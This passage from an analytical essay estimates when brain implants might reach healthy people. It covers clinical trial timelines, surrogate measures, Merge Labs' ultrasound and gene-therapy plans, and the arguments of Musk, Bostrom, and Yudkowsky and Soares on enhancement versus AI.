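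He does not think intelligence removes every delay, and he is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others. He blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on treatments that barely work, which need huge studies to show any benefit. Regulators can approve a very effective treatment quickly, as they did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months.

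Even a small implant trial can show a large benefit, such as letting people type who could not before. But a larger benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to detect. The COVID vaccine trials were quick partly because they enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, who needed an injection rather than a craniotomy.

Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) responds to a later interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might be shortened to a year. Teslo, who co-founded a project to reform trials, thinks he confuses a treatment's chance of success with the time needed to test it. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis drugs, for which researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, so companies still have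 to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

Serious harm from an implant is rare, so a regulator would have to wait for cases to occur even if an AI were nearly certain that an electrode was safe. The AI would also need data from human trials to become that certain.

Researchers could instead use a surrogate measure, an early sign that reliably predicts a later outcome, as bone density does for fractures. Teslo favours more of these and thinks AI could help find them. For implants, a change in electrical resistance or a subtle sign on a brain scan might predict damage years ahead, as the last row of the table would require.

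Validating a surrogate measure for implants would probably take a long time. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as a measure for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process, none of which is a shortage of intelligence. Implant researchers also have scattered data, and their scientific problem is harder. In the study of 980 removed electrodes, visible damage did not reliably show which ones still worked. Xing and colleagues conclude that no single test can establish long-term safety. Validation would also require many people who had already lived with implants for years, and very few such people exist today.

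Trial reform looks more achievable. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there start about twice as fast as American ones. A similar system elsewhere could bring forward the first implant in a healthy person by some months. But Teslo would let the FDA keep its power to intervene in high-risk cases, which would surely include surgery on a healthy brain.

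### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Developers could also save time by making the device so safe that regulators demand less evidence. Merge Labs hopes to do this with ultrasound. OpenAI invested in the company in a $252 million funding round in January 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. Altman has said he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", according to R&D World. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI forecasts that AI will speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering involved, and promises to work with Merge on scientific models.

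Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the plan most fully. Electrodes pick up only nearby neurons, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and, according to co-founder Sumner Norman, resolve details of about 100 micrometres. A cube of human cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons. Ultrasound alone does not detect neurons' electrical pulses, so Merge wants to give neurons proteins that would change the echo when the cell is active. It has not said how it would deliver the proteins, but gene therapy is the obvious method. The first device might sit on the dura, and an external version might follow one day.

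No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and making a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says the work will probably take many years.

BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an unofficial device directory, describes Merge's project as preclinical, with no published human data. Norman's previous organisation, Forest Neurotech, did image patients' brains with ultrasound. The skull is a serious obstacle because bone distorts and absorbs the waves, and the best results have come from people with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 another company, Aleph, published a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents this as a first step towards reading brain activity from blood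 flow. However, a map of vessels doesn't show what someone intends to type, and blood flow responds to neurons over seconds, which is very slow for typing.

Bridge Neurotech is trying to read brain activity through the skull, without an implant. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip that Neuralink used in its first implants. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge's first human study is enrolling healthy adults in California. Bridge can start with healthy volunteers because its method requires no surgery, which is a big advantage over Neuralink, whose trials exclude them. A third approach, from Subsense, also avoids surgery and involves snorting nanoparticles, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

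Merge's route would be much longer than Bridge's. A surgeon still has to open the skull to place a device on the dura, so Merge would need an investigational device exemption, a pivotal trial and a marketing application. The FDA would also have to assess the gene therapy. Its guidance recommends following recipients of some gene therapies for up to 15 years, and a surgeon can't remove a gene therapy. Like its rivals, Merge plans to begin with patients, so it would then have to make a separate case for use in healthy people.

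An external headset without gene therapy could reach healthy people far sooner. It would not count as an implanted BCI, so it would not bring forward the dates in the table. If it worked well, it might delay them by reducing demand for implants.

### Musk, Bostrom and the case for slowing AI

People who think about this race disagree about whether implants matter to its outcome.

Musk thinks they do. Besides the bandwidth argument described earlier, he made one about purpose on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. He said the thinking part of the brain is much cleverer than the emotional part but works largely to satisfy it, and that phones and computers already serve both. A benign AI might do the same, with people as the "source of will". On this view, a faster link keeps humans involved in a conversation that would otherwise be "like talking to a tree" for the AI.

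But people can say what they want in very few bits. "Find a cure for ALS" is five words. An AI that acts on people's wishes can take instructions by voice, and receiving them faster would give any other AI no reason to follow them. Musk's own conditions also make his timing less plausible. He would consider aiming for augmentation in healthy people once thousands of users had lived with the implant for years at minimal risk. That is close to the late case given earlier, in which the first healthy person receives an implant in 2046. He does want to give paralysed users faster-than-normal communication before then. In the same interview, he hoped for ten recipients by the end of 2024, and Neuralink had three in January 2025.

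The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants would outpace machine intelligence. He argued that healthy people can get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without risking infection and bleeding. His deeper objection was that sending the brain more information would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well. The eye already sends the brain around ten million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex is busy making sense of them. Anyone who could build a replacement for most of a brain, he reasoned, could build an artificial intelligence directly.

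Bostrom's argument has held up well, but it applies mainly to becoming superintelligent through an implant. A device that improved memory by a tenth would be worth having and would not require rebuilding the brain. Bostrom also thought it would be hard to translate between brains and machines because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Neural networks have since learned to decode individual people's attempted speech, which is some evidence against this view, although nobody has written an idea into a brain.

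In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and suggest using the time to make people smarter. Their best argument is that whether smarter people or superhuman AI comes first is partly a choice. If today's researchers can't work out how to make a superhuman AI safe, it seems sensible to get better researchers before building one.

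But on the middle estimates, the halt would have to delay top-expert AI by about 12 years for approved enhancement implants to come first, and governments would have to enforce it throughout. It would also forgo the help that stronger AI could give, so the later rows of the table would no longer apply. And the plan needs people who reason better, but no implant has made a healthy person reason better. Genetic methods may be more promising, though children born with an advantage would need two decades or so to grow up. Supporters can fairly reply that a pause would give ordinary researchers more time even if enhancement never arrived.

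### What could delay implants further

The middle date for a first healthy recipient assumes 300 people in a row without permanent harm. That is optimistic even for a fairly safe device. If the true risk were 0.5% per person, the chance of no cases among 300 people would be 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. At 0.1%, it would be 74%. After a single case, the company would need about 170 more recipients, which would take 34 months at five operations a month.

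The reaction to an injury could delay elective use more than the statistics would. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder that diet and drugs kept under control, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA suspended the gene-therapy trials at the institute responsible, and the whole field lost support. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Many other problems contributed to that delay, but the case is a worrying precedent, especially because Gelsinger, like a healthy person volunteering for a brain implant, could have lived without the treatment.

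A company's failure would probably delay the field less now than it once did. After Cyberkinetics sold its patents in 2009, 12 years passed before another company got permission for a US trial of a permanent implant. Several companies are now competing, though Neuralink is well ahead in the United States. Neuralink took 34 months to get from its first human implant to permission for a pivotal trial. At the same pace, Paradromics, which implanted its first long-term users in 2026, would reach that stage in 2029.

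Lack of insurance coverage would slow the growth of the safety record. In the late case, regulators want to see 3,000 recipients, and Neuralink implants 400 people a year after approval in May 2032. If patchy coverage halved the rate to 200 a year, the company would reach 3,000 in 2047 instead of 2039, and the first healthy recipient would move from May 2046 to November 2053. Elective users would presumably pay for their own implants, but they can't get them until enough patients have received theirs.

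Demand is harder to predict, and AI could raise or lower it. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will feel willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Blania thinks a brain link is as important as the AI because it would make the technology meaningful to people.

But better AI also makes fast input less valuable. The powerful AI that Amodei describes could work alone for days or weeks on one request. Dictating a 100-word request at 150 words a minute takes 40 seconds, so a link ten times as fast would save 36 seconds on a week of work, which is too little to persuade many people to have brain surgery.

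Some people might want the implant for its own sake. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Noland Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg and was not particularly bothered by having his skull opened. But Arbaugh had also spent eight years in a wheelchair, tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth.
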